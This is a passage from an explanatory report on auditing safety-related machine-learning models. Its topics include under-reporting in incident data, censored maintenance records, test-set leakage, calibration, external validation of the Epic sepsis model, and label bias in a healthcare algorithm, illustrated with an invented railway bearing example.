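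Merging can also permanently destroy information. NASA surveyed pilots by telephone to measure how often safety events happened. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) found that the questionnaires combined events from very different parts of aviation, and that nobody could separate them afterwards. Because of this and other flaws, the National Academies recommended against using the public data to calculate rates or trends.

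### Who reports, and why

In 1975 the FAA started its own incident reporting programme and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association. The airline pilots' union had argued that the reports could not go to the regulator. NASA took over in 1976 and was soon getting about 400 reports a month. The number of incidents can hardly have changed that much, but people had become willing to report them.

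Air traffic controllers also filed many more reports once they had their own voluntary reporting scheme, as Rosenkrans describes in *Partners and Programs* (2012). A model trained on data from before and after such a change could easily treat the increase in reports as an increase in danger.

Reporters' incentives affect which events are reported as well as how many. The FAA waives penalties for most inadvertent violations if the person files a report within ten days, so pilots who have broken a rule have a reason to file that pilots who only saw a hazard don't. In the 1990s, ASRS received disproportionately many reports of altitude deviations because computers at control centres were good at detecting them. The number of reports also depends on how they reach ASRS. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected about 107,100 of 126,000 ASRS reports a year to come through airlines that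 forward their employees' reports. If a large airline stopped forwarding them, its apparent number of incidents could fall sharply even if it flew no differently.

The people who run ASRS acknowledge that they don't know what share of all incidents is reported to it, or whether that share has stayed the same over time. They claim only that at least as many events of a given kind occurred as were reported. The FAA advises that ASRS information "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends", but considers it very effective for identifying hazards. The same caution applies to the FAA's plan to search federal data for places with more safety problems than normal, if the search relies on voluntary reports. An airport could appear to have more problems because its pilots and controllers are more conscientious about reporting them.

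Some events go unrecorded because there is no form for them. In Univision's translated article on the FAA's use of AI, Kristy Kiernan, an aviation safety specialist at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, says the common claim that human error causes 80% of accidents ignores the times when a person kept a flight safe, because nobody recorded them. A model trained only on accidents will therefore learn from data in which people appear mostly as a cause of trouble.

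Outsiders can measure under-reporting if they have an independent list of events. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the US health department's inspector general used a list of patient harm events from an earlier review of Medicare patients discharged from hospital in October 2018. Inspectors checked whether the hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems had captured those events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, in surveys covering 266 events at 154 hospitals, the hospitals had missed 49%, and the inspectors could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. That leaves about 35% that the hospitals had definitely captured.

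Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and hospitals did not routinely record another 18%, so concealment was not the main explanation. An earlier HHS OIG study estimated that incident reporting systems had captured only 14% of harm events. Comparing the two studies does not show that hospitals improved, because the later one also counted other surveillance systems.

### Two depots with the same number of failures

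The invented railway has two depots, North and South. Each maintains 5,000 bearings, of which 30 fail every year. North's staff record 90% of their depot's bearing failures, while South's staff record 50%.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 30 | 30 |
| Recorded failures | 27 | 15 |
| Monthly scores | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Real failure rate | 0.050% | 0.050% |
| Recorded failure rate | 0.045% | 0.025% |

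North looks 1.8 times as risky as South. In general,

ratio of recorded rates = ratio of real rates × ratio of recording rates,

and here the ratio of real rates is 1, so the whole difference comes from recording (0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8). A model trained on these records will give North's bearings higher scores. Leaving the depot's name out of the inputs may not prevent this, because the model can pick up the same difference from the routes or wagon types that each depot handles.

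If the railway assigns inspectors in proportion to predicted failures, nearly two-thirds of them go to North. South gets fewer inspectors even though it has just as many failing bearings and is worse at recording them. The extra inspectors at North may also find more failures to record, which would raise its apparent risk again.

An ordinary test would not reveal the mistake. The model predicts 27 failures at North and 15 at South, and the test records contain the same numbers, so its calibration looks perfect. If a new manager then persuaded South's staff to record 90% of their failures, the depot's apparent risk would rise by 80%, and the model would seem to have underestimated it.

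### Parts replaced before they fail

Even perfect maintenance records can lack failure times, because mechanics replace some parts before they fail. When a mechanic replaces a bearing before it fails, the railway knows it lasted until that day but not how much longer it would have lasted. Statisticians call such a record *censored*.

Suppose the railway has collected 100 monthly records of very hot bearings over several years. Mechanics replaced the 50 bearings that looked worst, 25 of which would otherwise have failed within the month. Of the 50 left in service, 5 failed that month, so the risk without intervention was 30 in 100, or 30%. If the railway labels every replaced bearing "did not fail", the risk appears to be 5 in 100, or 5%. If it deletes those bearings from the data, the risk appears to be 5 in 50, or 10%. A model trained on either version of the data would greatly underestimate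 the risk, and mechanics who relied on it would replace fewer hot bearings.

Deleting the replaced bearings from the records doesn't work, because the mechanics chose the worst ones to replace. If the railway replaced bearings at a fixed mileage instead, it could calculate the failure rate more easily, dividing the number of failures by the number of months that bearings of that mileage spent in service and counting each bearing until its removal. This works only if the bearings removed were no closer to failing than similar ones left in place. Otherwise, somebody has to strip and examine the old parts, since the railway can't leave suspect bearings under trains to see whether they fail. If a model's alarms lead to replacements, its future records will likewise not show whether the replaced parts would have failed.

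Medical treatment can hide risk just as maintenance does. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a well-known case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a simpler system trained on the same data produced a readable rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

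Doctors knew this was backwards. Patients with a history of asthma usually went straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model had correctly found that asthma patients survived more often, but the hospital needed to know what would happen if it sent them home, without the intensive care that had improved their survival.

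The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern about asthma, and they could not tell what else it had learned that no readable rule had revealed. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that graphs each input's contribution. They found the asthma effect again, which an expert can correct by hand in this kind of model. A doctor could see that something was wrong with the asthma rule, but a distortion in the railway's records could be harder to recognise because staff would not be surprised to hear that North has more failures than South.

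### Tracing the records and finding the gaps

A checker should begin with *data lineage*, the history of each record from its origin to the training set. The checker can trace 50 rows labelled "bearing failed" back to the mechanics' original reports, then trace 50 reports forward. Tracing back reveals wrong codes, mismatched wheelsets and misplaced dates, while tracing forward reveals reports that never reached the training set. The checker should also list every rule for excluding records and every change to the forms, codes and software. For example, NASA announced in 2026 that it was updating the structure of the ASRS database, and asked people who process its downloads with automated scripts how changes might affect them. A script written for the old layout could put values in the wrong column without producing an error.

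For each label, the checker should also ask what staff could have done between the prediction and the outcome. That question would have exposed both the replaced bearings and the intensive care. Tracing a record's lineage can't uncover an event that nobody reported, and it can't go back past the point where the originals no longer exist. NASA destroys its originals of ASRS reports to protect reporters, so nobody can trace a record back to the person who wrote it, but there would be fewer reports without that protection.

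Cleaning the data can introduce new errors. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists managing the quality of Europe's central repository of safety reports as a possible use of machine learning. If a model corrects the records, a checker needs to know which entries it changed and what they were before.

The next check is whether the records cover the operating domain. Adelard recommends that training data represent the kinds of case the model will meet and how common each kind is. The railway can tabulate conditions, such as air temperature against axle load, and count the records and failures in each cell. Suppose that 3,000 of a year's 120,000 scores come from days of hard frost, and that none of those bearings failed. At the usual failure rate, the railway would expect only 1.5 failures in 3,000 scores, and would see none 22% of the time. The rule of three shows only that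 the failure rate in frost is probably below 0.1%, which is twice the usual rate, so frost might have no effect on the risk or might double it.

Informa Markets describes a larger gap in a study of near misses between aircraft in 50 busy urban areas. During the study period, May 2015 to April 2018, the United States had 23 midair collisions, none of them in those areas. Most happened in rural or suburban places. A model trained on the near misses would have had no data from anywhere that aircraft collided. A coverage table can reveal such a gap if it includes location, but it can't show a condition that nobody recorded, and a cell full of records may still contain wrong labels.

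### Estimating the failures that nobody recorded

To find missing events, the checker needs a second source whose authors had their own reasons for writing things down. Suppose an outside contractor overhauls some of the railway's wheelsets and reports any failed bearings it finds. The checker matches the contractor's reports to the workshop's by serial number and date:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
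| Workshop's recorded failures | 27 | 15 |
| Contractor's recorded failures | 20 | 20 |
| Failures on both lists | 18 | 10 |
| Share of contractor's failures that the workshop recorded | 90% | 50% |

Linking the two lists shows the difference between the depots. It also identifies ten real failures at South that the workshop had missed, which the engineers can add to the training data. But it does not directly count failures missing from both lists. The hospital inspectors had the same limitation, because their results could not include any harm that their own review had missed.

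*Capture-recapture* estimates that hidden remainder. Ecologists developed the method to count animals that they could not all catch. They might mark 100 fish, release them, and later catch another 50. If 10 of the 50 have marks, then about a fifth of all the fish do, so the lake holds about 500. For two lists of failures, the formula is

total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both.

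At South this gives 15 × 20 / 10 = 30, and at North 27 × 20 / 18 = 30. The two lists for South contain 25 different failures, so about five are missing from both. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and a 95% interval for South runs from about 26 to 42.

The formula assumes that being on one list does not make a failure more or less likely to be on the other, but often it does. Spectacular failures tend to attract attention and appear on both lists, while less noticeable ones appear on neither. If this raised the overlap at South from 10 to 12, the estimate would drop to 25, omitting five real failures. The estimate can also be too high. If mechanics left the paperwork to the contractor whenever they knew a wheelset was going there, the overlap might be only 8, and the estimate would rise to almost 38. Mistyped serial numbers also raise the estimate, because they hide true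 matches. A third list can help detect such dependence, but failures that leave no trace anywhere will still be missed.

### Relabelling a sample without seeing the original labels

The last check concerns the records that do exist. The checker draws 200 wheelset removals at random and gives the reports, photographs and any surviving parts to an experienced engineer. The engineer decides whether each bearing had failed, without seeing the original label or the model's score, since either could influence the decision. Suppose the results are:

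| | Engineer: failed | Engineer: not failed |
|---|---|---|
| Database: failed | 24 | 16 |
| Database: not failed | 16 | 144 |

The engineer and the database agree on 168 of the 200 cases, or 84%. This sounds good, but most of the bearings had not failed, so the two would often agree by luck. Each puts 20% of the cases under "failed". If they did so at random, they would agree 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, corrects for this:

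κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A value of 0.5 is poor for a label on which safety depends. As the table shows, the engineer confirmed only 24 of the 40 recorded failures and found 16 more among the bearings that the database listed as sound. Kappa also depends on how common failures are in the sample, so the checker should publish the whole table with it.

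A second engineer should label the same cases separately. If the two engineers agree with each other but not with the database, the clerks probably made mistakes. If the engineers disagree with each other, the railway may not have defined "failed" clearly enough, which more careful clerks could not fix. Even when the engineers agree, their labels may be wrong because both followed the same mistaken guideline. Relabelling also can't find events that never reached the database, and it would not have helped with the pneumonia model, whose labels were correct.

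### Why more data does not cure a systematic distortion

More data reduces random error. It does nothing about an error that has the same cause in every record. For an average taken from n independent records, statisticians express this as

average squared error = bias² + variance / n.

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero while the first stays the same. At the two depots, one year of records gives a risk ratio of 1.8 with a 95% interval from about 0.96 to 3.4, which just includes the true ratio of 1. After ten years at the same recording rates, the counts are 270 and 150, and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.2. It now excludes the true ratio, so the railway would wrongly conclude with confidence that the risks at the two depots differ.

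Adding records from other depots doesn't help either unless someone knows how thoroughly each depot reports. The National Research Council, in its assessment of NASA's pilot survey, explains that valid statistical conclusions about a population require *probability sampling*, in which every case has a known probability of being selected at random. Voluntary reports don't meet that condition, however many there are. ASRS had received more than two million by the end of 2023, but its operators still could not use them to work out how often incidents happen.

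A smaller amount of better data can be more useful. If the railway had one team strip every wheelset removed from either depot for a year, and they found 30 failed bearings at each, the interval for the risk ratio would run from about 0.6 to 1.7. That is wider than the interval from ten years of paperwork, but it contains the true ratio.

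## Testing the model on data it has not seen

The railway needs its checked records both to build and to test the bearing model, but it can't use the same record for both. A model with many weights can partly memorise its training records, so it may do well on them but badly on new ones. Engineers therefore hold some records back as a test set, and what the test shows depends on which records they choose.

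### Dividing the records by bearing, date and depot

The simplest method is to shuffle all the rows and hold back a fifth of them. Suppose the railway takes daily readings to get more data, and labels each one "failed" if the bearing failed within the next 30 days. Each failing bearing contributes 30 rows that look much alike, and a random split puts about 24 in the training set and six in the test set. The model can learn to recognise that bearing from its mileage, age and some quirk in its vibration, and then get the six test rows right without having learned what failing bearings have in common. Hospital data pose the same problem, because one patient may have dozens of test results.

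This is a form of *leakage*, where the training or test data contain information that nobody would have when using the model. Leakage inflates test scores. The daily rows also make the test look larger than it is, since a year's 60 failures produce 1,800 rows labelled "failed".

To avoid this, engineers split the data according to what will be new in service. The workshop keeps fitting new bearings, so all the rows from one bearing should go in the same set. The model also has to predict next year's failures, so the engineers might train it on records up to the end of 2024 and test it on 2025. If a bad batch of grease ruined bearings in the spring of 2025, a random split would let the model train on some of those failures and be tested on the others. The engineers should also leave a month's gap between the two sets, because the label on a reading from late December depends on what happened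 in January.

Splitting by site means training the model at one depot and testing it at the other. This could expose the uneven recording at North and South, which an ordinary test missed. A model trained only on North's records would predict about 27 failures a year at South, which recorded 15. The gap could be chance in a single year, but if it persisted, the railway would have to look for a reason. It couldn't tell from the test which depot's records were wrong.

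Splitting by date alone leaves many of the same bearings in both the training and test data. That is acceptable if the railway will use the model only on its present fleet, because the test then resembles how the model will be used. If the railway plans to sell the model to another railway, it needs to test on bearings, dates and depots that are all absent from the training data, and each restriction leaves fewer failures to test on.

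Even a well-chosen test set can give misleading results if engineers reuse it to compare versions of a model. Suppose they test 20 versions on the same 60 failures, and every version has a true miss rate of 10%. If the versions' misses were unrelated, the chance that at least one version missed two or fewer failures would be about two in three. That version's measured miss rate would be about 3% or less. Engineers should compare versions on a separate validation set and use the test set once, at the end.

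### How common leakage is and how much it matters

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, searched for reviews that had found errors in their own fields' use of machine learning, and found 22 from 17 fields. The reviews identified 294 affected studies, and leakage was a problem in every field. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. These figures don't show what share of all studies have leakage, because nobody drew a representative sample. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their count a lower bound, since most reviewers read the articles but not the code.

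Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Four arise when researchers fail to keep training and test data apart, because they have no test set, prepare the data before splitting them, choose the inputs by looking at all the data, or leave in duplicates. Another type is an input that gives away the answer, such as using blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. For the bearing model, an order for a replacement wheelset would be such an input. The other three types involve a test set that doesn't match the intended use. It may contain records older than the training data, include the same people or machines as the training data, or leave out difficult cases.

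In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) checked whether leakage persisted in research on bearing faults by examining 18 papers published in 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, such as load, and one didn't specify. None reported keeping each bearing's data entirely in either the training set or the test set, and all claimed results of at least 94%. The sample was small and informal, with ten papers picked at random from one journal's relevant articles and eight gathered elsewhere. However, earlier reviews had found the same problem in over 90% of papers.

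They also measured the effect. Earlier comparisons had moved bearings out of the training set to avoid leakage, so the drop in performance could have come from having less varied training data. Vieira and colleagues kept the trained neural network fixed and changed only the test set. They used 17 bearings from Paderborn University and measured performance with the AUROC, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen faulty case above a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 50%. The columns show three ways of presenting the vibration signal to the network:

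| Source of the test recordings | Raw signal | Frequency spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings absent from training | 54% | 61% | 77% |
| Training bearings under a new operating condition | 87% | 92% | 88% |
| Training bearings, same condition, another recording | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With the raw signal, the network was barely better than guessing on new bearings but almost perfect on new recordings of familiar ones. A buyer who saw only the bottom row would also have no reason to prefer the envelope spectrum, which worked best on new bearings. In a simulation, Vieira and colleagues found that leakage could make the worse of two models look better. Leakage also raised measured accuracy above 90.3%, the highest any model could truly have achieved on those data.

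The original Paderborn study provides some contrary evidence. It reported 98.3% accuracy, apparently using a strict split by bearing, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce this result. Their own results on new bearings varied widely from one split to another, as expected with so few bearings.

### Ranking, calibration and performance at the threshold

The AUROC measures ranking ability, which is how well the scores put failing bearings above sound ones. It says nothing about any particular threshold. Suppose the railway tests two models on its usual 60 failures and 119,940 sound scores:

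| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failing bearings' scores | 54 fall among the top 1% of sound scores, 6 are spread evenly among the rest | All 60 are spread evenly among the top 11% of sound scores |
| AUROC | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Failures caught at a 1% false alarm rate | 54 | 5 or 6 |
| False alarms if it catches 54 | about 1,200 | about 11,900 |

In model A, the 54 high-scoring failures outrank 99.5% of sound bearings on average, and the other six outrank 49.5%, so the AUROC is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.495 = 0.945. In model B, the average failure outranks 94.5% of sound bearings, so its AUROC is also 0.945. But the workshop can open only 1,500 bearings a year. At a 1% false alarm rate, model A misses 10% of failures and model B misses 91%.

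Calibration is separate from both ranking and performance at the threshold. Dividing all of a well-calibrated model's scores by ten would not change the order of the bearings or the AUROC, but the predicted probabilities would be ten times too low, and many alarms would disappear if the threshold stayed the same. A model that gave every bearing a score of 0.0005, the base rate, would be well calibrated but useless, because it could not rank the bearings.

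To check calibration, the tester sorts the scores into bands and compares predicted with observed failures in each. The bands around the threshold matter most, because errors there change what people do. An average over all bands can hide these errors, since nearly all bearings have very low scores. Menke, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited* that a summary of calibration error doesn't replace checking false alarms and missed detections at the threshold.

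Researchers often report only how well a model ranks cases. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies, with AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.99. Only eight of them reported calibration, and only three tested a model on outside data.

### The Epic sepsis model outside its supplier's tests

*External validation* means testing a finished model on data from sites or periods that were not used to build it. Hospitals have done this with a widely used American model whose details they could not see. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released the model in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The first version was a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the simplest bearing model. It was opaque because Epic sold it as a proprietary product, not because it was complex.

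Outside tests of the Epic sepsis model were disappointing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two emergency departments in Houston, cites research on admitted patients in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at the standard alert thresholds. Only 12% of its warnings in that research were right, so it gave about seven false warnings for every true one. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the model's AUROC in external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

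One possible reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the model could score well by relying on suspicions they already had. The antibiotic order resembles the order for a replacement wheelset.

Epic released a second version in 2022, a more complex model built from many decision trees. Epic said that by August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The old version kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

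The new version did better everywhere, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. But the score needed to catch 60% was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far more alerts or miss far more cases than it expected.

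The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. This exclusion removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as misses, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

To find out whether doctors could learn anything new from the model, Wong and colleagues also calculated the AUROC using only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. It fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases the model caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the health system. This is better evidence of usefulness than a high AUROC alone, although it doesn't show that patients were treated sooner.

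The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, or 288 scores in a three-day stay. Tuttle and colleagues analysed 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area in two ways, using a version of the model not tuned to local patients. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

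The per-patient method makes the model look better because it uses knowledge of who later developed sepsis and when. For those patients, it considers only the eight hours before onset and discards any earlier false alerts. Most patients without sepsis went home within hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alert. The hourly result is closer to what a nurse would experience, but it depends on the chosen time window, and 0.62 may be unusually low. With a 12-hour window, Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 for their locally tuned versions.

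To reduce the number of alerts, Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeats. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting alerts for eight hours after each one, and the AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. They suggest that early false alerts suppressed later correct ones. Their study is a preprint from one health system, but a hospital that plans to mute alerts should at least test the model with muting on.

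### Accurate models that choose bad settings

Many models are supposed to help someone choose an action, but accurate predictions don't guarantee good choices. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) demonstrated this in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, using a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an industrial chemical. They trained neural networks to predict the concentrations of chemicals in the plant, then used the networks to look for the most profitable values of five settings: three feed rates, the share of gas to recycle and the reactor temperature. Because the plant was simulated, they could also find the single combination that was actually best, which earned about $293 a second.

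The researchers made the task easier than it would be in a real plant. Their data came from 200 random changes of settings, covering exactly the range they would later search with the models, so no model had to extrapolate. They held back 30% of the data to check the predictions and tune the training. They trained 20 networks for each of six cases, starting from different random weights. Four cases had the known mass balances built in, so the networks learned only the reaction rates. The other two used fully black-box models.

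| Model | Training data | Error on held-back data | Found the best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known balances built in | Reaction rates | 0.7% | Yes |
| Known balances built in | Concentrations, starting from the weights learned from reaction rates | 1.5% | Occasionally |
| Known balances built in | Concentrations | 2.2% | Not reliably |
| Known balances built in | Concentrations with noise | 2.2% | Not reliably |
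| Black box | Concentrations | 4.8% | Not reliably |
| Black box | Concentrations with noise | 4.8% | Not reliably |

All six cases passed the usual accuracy checks, but Dake and colleagues judged five of them useless for choosing settings. In the simulated plant, the worst settings recommended by the models with built-in balances lost just over 30% of the profit, and the worst from the black-box models lost more than 50%. The only reliable case needed measurements of reaction rates, which a real plant wouldn't have. Within each case, all 20 networks predicted nearly the same concentrations, so comparing their predictions would not have revealed the problem.

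The networks could predict concentrations well while getting the underlying reaction rates wrong. Those errors created false peaks in the predicted profit, the "phantom optima" of the title. A small average error does little to prevent this, because the search selects the point with the highest predicted profit, which tends to be where the model overestimates profit. Small errors also mattered because profit was only 7.4% of revenue. A model that overestimated vinyl acetate output by 2% but got the costs right would overestimate profit by about 27%.

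Training could even make a good model worse. In one case, the researchers started with weights that already led to the best settings, then trained the network on error-free concentrations. The standard training software moved the weights away from that solution, but the damage was not visible in either the training error or the validation error. A smaller learning rate, which changes the weights less at each step, reduced the drift. Dake and colleagues object that this only preserves a good solution someone has already supplied.

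The study covers one simulated process, and the 30% and 50% losses are worst cases, so they can't be used to predict another plant's losses. They do show that a low prediction error is not enough to validate a recommendation and that the decision itself needs testing too. Menke and colleagues make a similar case for underground carbon storage, where they want benchmarks to score, for example, whether a model ranks control strategies correctly.

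The bearing model is meant to help decide which wheelsets to open, so a test would count the failures prevented and the workshop hours used, and compare them with inspection by mileage. Old records can't fully supply these numbers, because they don't show when a replaced bearing would have failed. The railway could build a simulator in which the best choice of inspections is known, but the results would be only as good as its assumptions about how bearings wear. It could also use the model to choose inspections on a random half of its trains and use mileage on the rest. With 60 failures a year, that trial would take years to detect a modest difference. SMART needs a similar test, because a correct forecast of congestion doesn't show that the suggested departure times reduce delays overall.

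### Testing from the outside

An operator that can't see inside a model can still run it if the contract allows. The safest way to begin is *shadow running*, in which the model scores live data while nobody acts on its output. The Boston hospitals ran Epic's second version this way for about 11 weeks. Shadow running exposes many kinds of leakage, because live data contain no information from the future, and it also reveals practical faults such as late sensor readings. If the supplier promised about 104 alarms a month and the railway counts 400, the railway will know within weeks that something is wrong. An excessive miss rate takes longer to notice, because 29 failures take about six months to occur.

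The main drawback of shadow running is the delay. If the model works as claimed, it will flag about 27 failing bearings in those six months while the railway leaves them in service. The railway might therefore decide beforehand that staff must act on extremely high scores, and report those cases separately. If staff see the other scores and quietly inspect those bearings, the shadow run no longer shows what would have happened without the model. An unexplained rise in inspections of high-scoring bearings would reveal this.

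A second test is to build a simple model, such as a formula with a dozen weights, and run both models on the same unseen cases. This takes some weeks of an analyst's time and requires the operator's own labelled records. Complex models often have less of an advantage than people expect. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage in studies predicting civil wars, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. On one set of bearing data, Vieira and colleagues got an AUROC of 85% from a combination of decision trees that used measurements chosen by engineers, compared with 75% from their best neural network, although the network did better on two other data sets.

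Suppose that, at the same number of false alarms, the supplier's model catches 54 of 60 failures and the rival catches 51. The two models probably caught most of the same failures, so the comparison depends on the few that only one of them caught. If the supplier's model caught five that the rival missed, and the rival caught two that the supplier's model missed, the comparison rests on seven cases. Two equally good models would split seven cases at least that unevenly 45% of the time, so the railway would have little evidence of a gain that justified using the opaque model. The comparison can also mislead if both models learned from the same faulty labels. Both would rate North's bearings as riskier than South's, and their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

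Testing with stress inputs takes even less effort. The tester changes a real record in a way that should have a predictable effect and checks whether the score responds as expected. For example, the model should not rate a bearing as safer when its temperature rises and everything else stays the same. If the temperature sensor fails, the system should report a fault, but some systems fill the gap with the fleet's average temperature, which would make an overheating bearing look normal. Menke and colleagues include sensor dropout and unlikely but physically possible conditions in their proposed checklist for such models.

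Running each query takes almost no effort, so most of the work is for the engineers, who have to think of the right change and know what should happen. A tester could have added asthma to a pneumonia patient's record and seen the predicted risk of death fall, without looking inside the model, but only by thinking to try asthma. Stress inputs also don't show how often a weakness will matter in service.

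*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) describes a guided, automated search for test inputs that make a model fail, using only the model's outputs. People first list the conditions that might matter. A large language model picks a combination of them, a converter turns it into a test input, and the program records whether the model under test fails. A statistical model uses these results to estimate which other combinations are likely to cause failures and how uncertain each estimate is. In a fixed share of steps, the program ignores the language model's choice and tries the combination estimated to be most likely to cause a failure.

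Martin and colleagues first tested the method on image classifiers whose training data deliberately left out some of the 100 combinations of digit and colour. The search worked well when they had removed one whole digit or one whole colour, but much less well when they had removed ten combinations at random, because there was no pattern to follow. They then applied it to AirTrack, a system that looks for other aircraft in camera images. Five categories, including cloud cover, season and background, gave 1,440 combinations, and the search found failures faster than random testing.

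With 1,440 combinations, an operator could try them all. Guided search becomes more useful as the list grows, since five more categories with five options each would give 4.5 million combinations. The operator needs permission to run many queries and a realistic way to create the inputs. The AirTrack tests used AI-generated backgrounds, so an apparent failure might come from an artificial image rather than from the weather it depicts. The operator should try to reproduce such failures with real recordings. A search that finds no failures doesn't show that none exist, because it can miss isolated ones and can't find any that depend on a condition nobody listed, such as a new kind of grease. The share of failures found in a search also doesn't estimate the miss rate in service.

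## Checking whether recommendations are unfair

A model can pass all of these tests and still serve one group badly, because most test results are averages. Suppose the bearing model misses 6 of the railway's 60 failures, which is the 10% it is allowed. Two contractors overhaul the wheelsets. The model misses 2 of the 50 failures (4%) in the larger contractor's wheelsets and 4 of the 10 (40%) in the smaller contractor's. People on trains with the smaller contractor's wheelsets are much less safe than you would expect from the average.

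The smaller contractor might use a grease that quiets failing bearings, or its wheelsets might be too rare in the training data for the model to learn how they fail. The workshop might also record its failures differently, or the sensors might misread its bearings. Similar problems affect groups of patients and workers, where the errors can amount to discrimination.

### A label that understates one group's needs

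American hospitals and insurers use commercial models to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such models score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used model at a large academic hospital. The researchers had information that outsiders rarely get, including the model's inputs, its scores, the label its supplier had trained it to predict and the patients' later health.

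The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The model did not use race as an input. Its supplier had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, a proxy label for the need for care. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes led Black patients to receive less care.

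Checking the scores only against cost, the model's own label, would have missed the problem. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the model was well calibrated for cost in both groups. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health.

To estimate its effect, they simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation assumes that the number of chronic conditions is a good measure of need, which is debatable because a count ignores severity. However, blood pressure and blood tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients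 were sicker than White patients with the same score.

The researchers then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the label:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
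| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels seem reasonable, and each model predicted the other two outcomes fairly well. But the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group most likely to get help.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the supplier, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with a combined index of health and cost, while keeping the inputs and training method the same, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This experiment used past records, so it does not show how many more patients later got help.

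### An instrument that reads people differently

Measurements can also introduce bias before a model receives them. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, said when it announced draft guidance that current evidence suggests the accuracy of these devices differs between people with lighter and darker skin.

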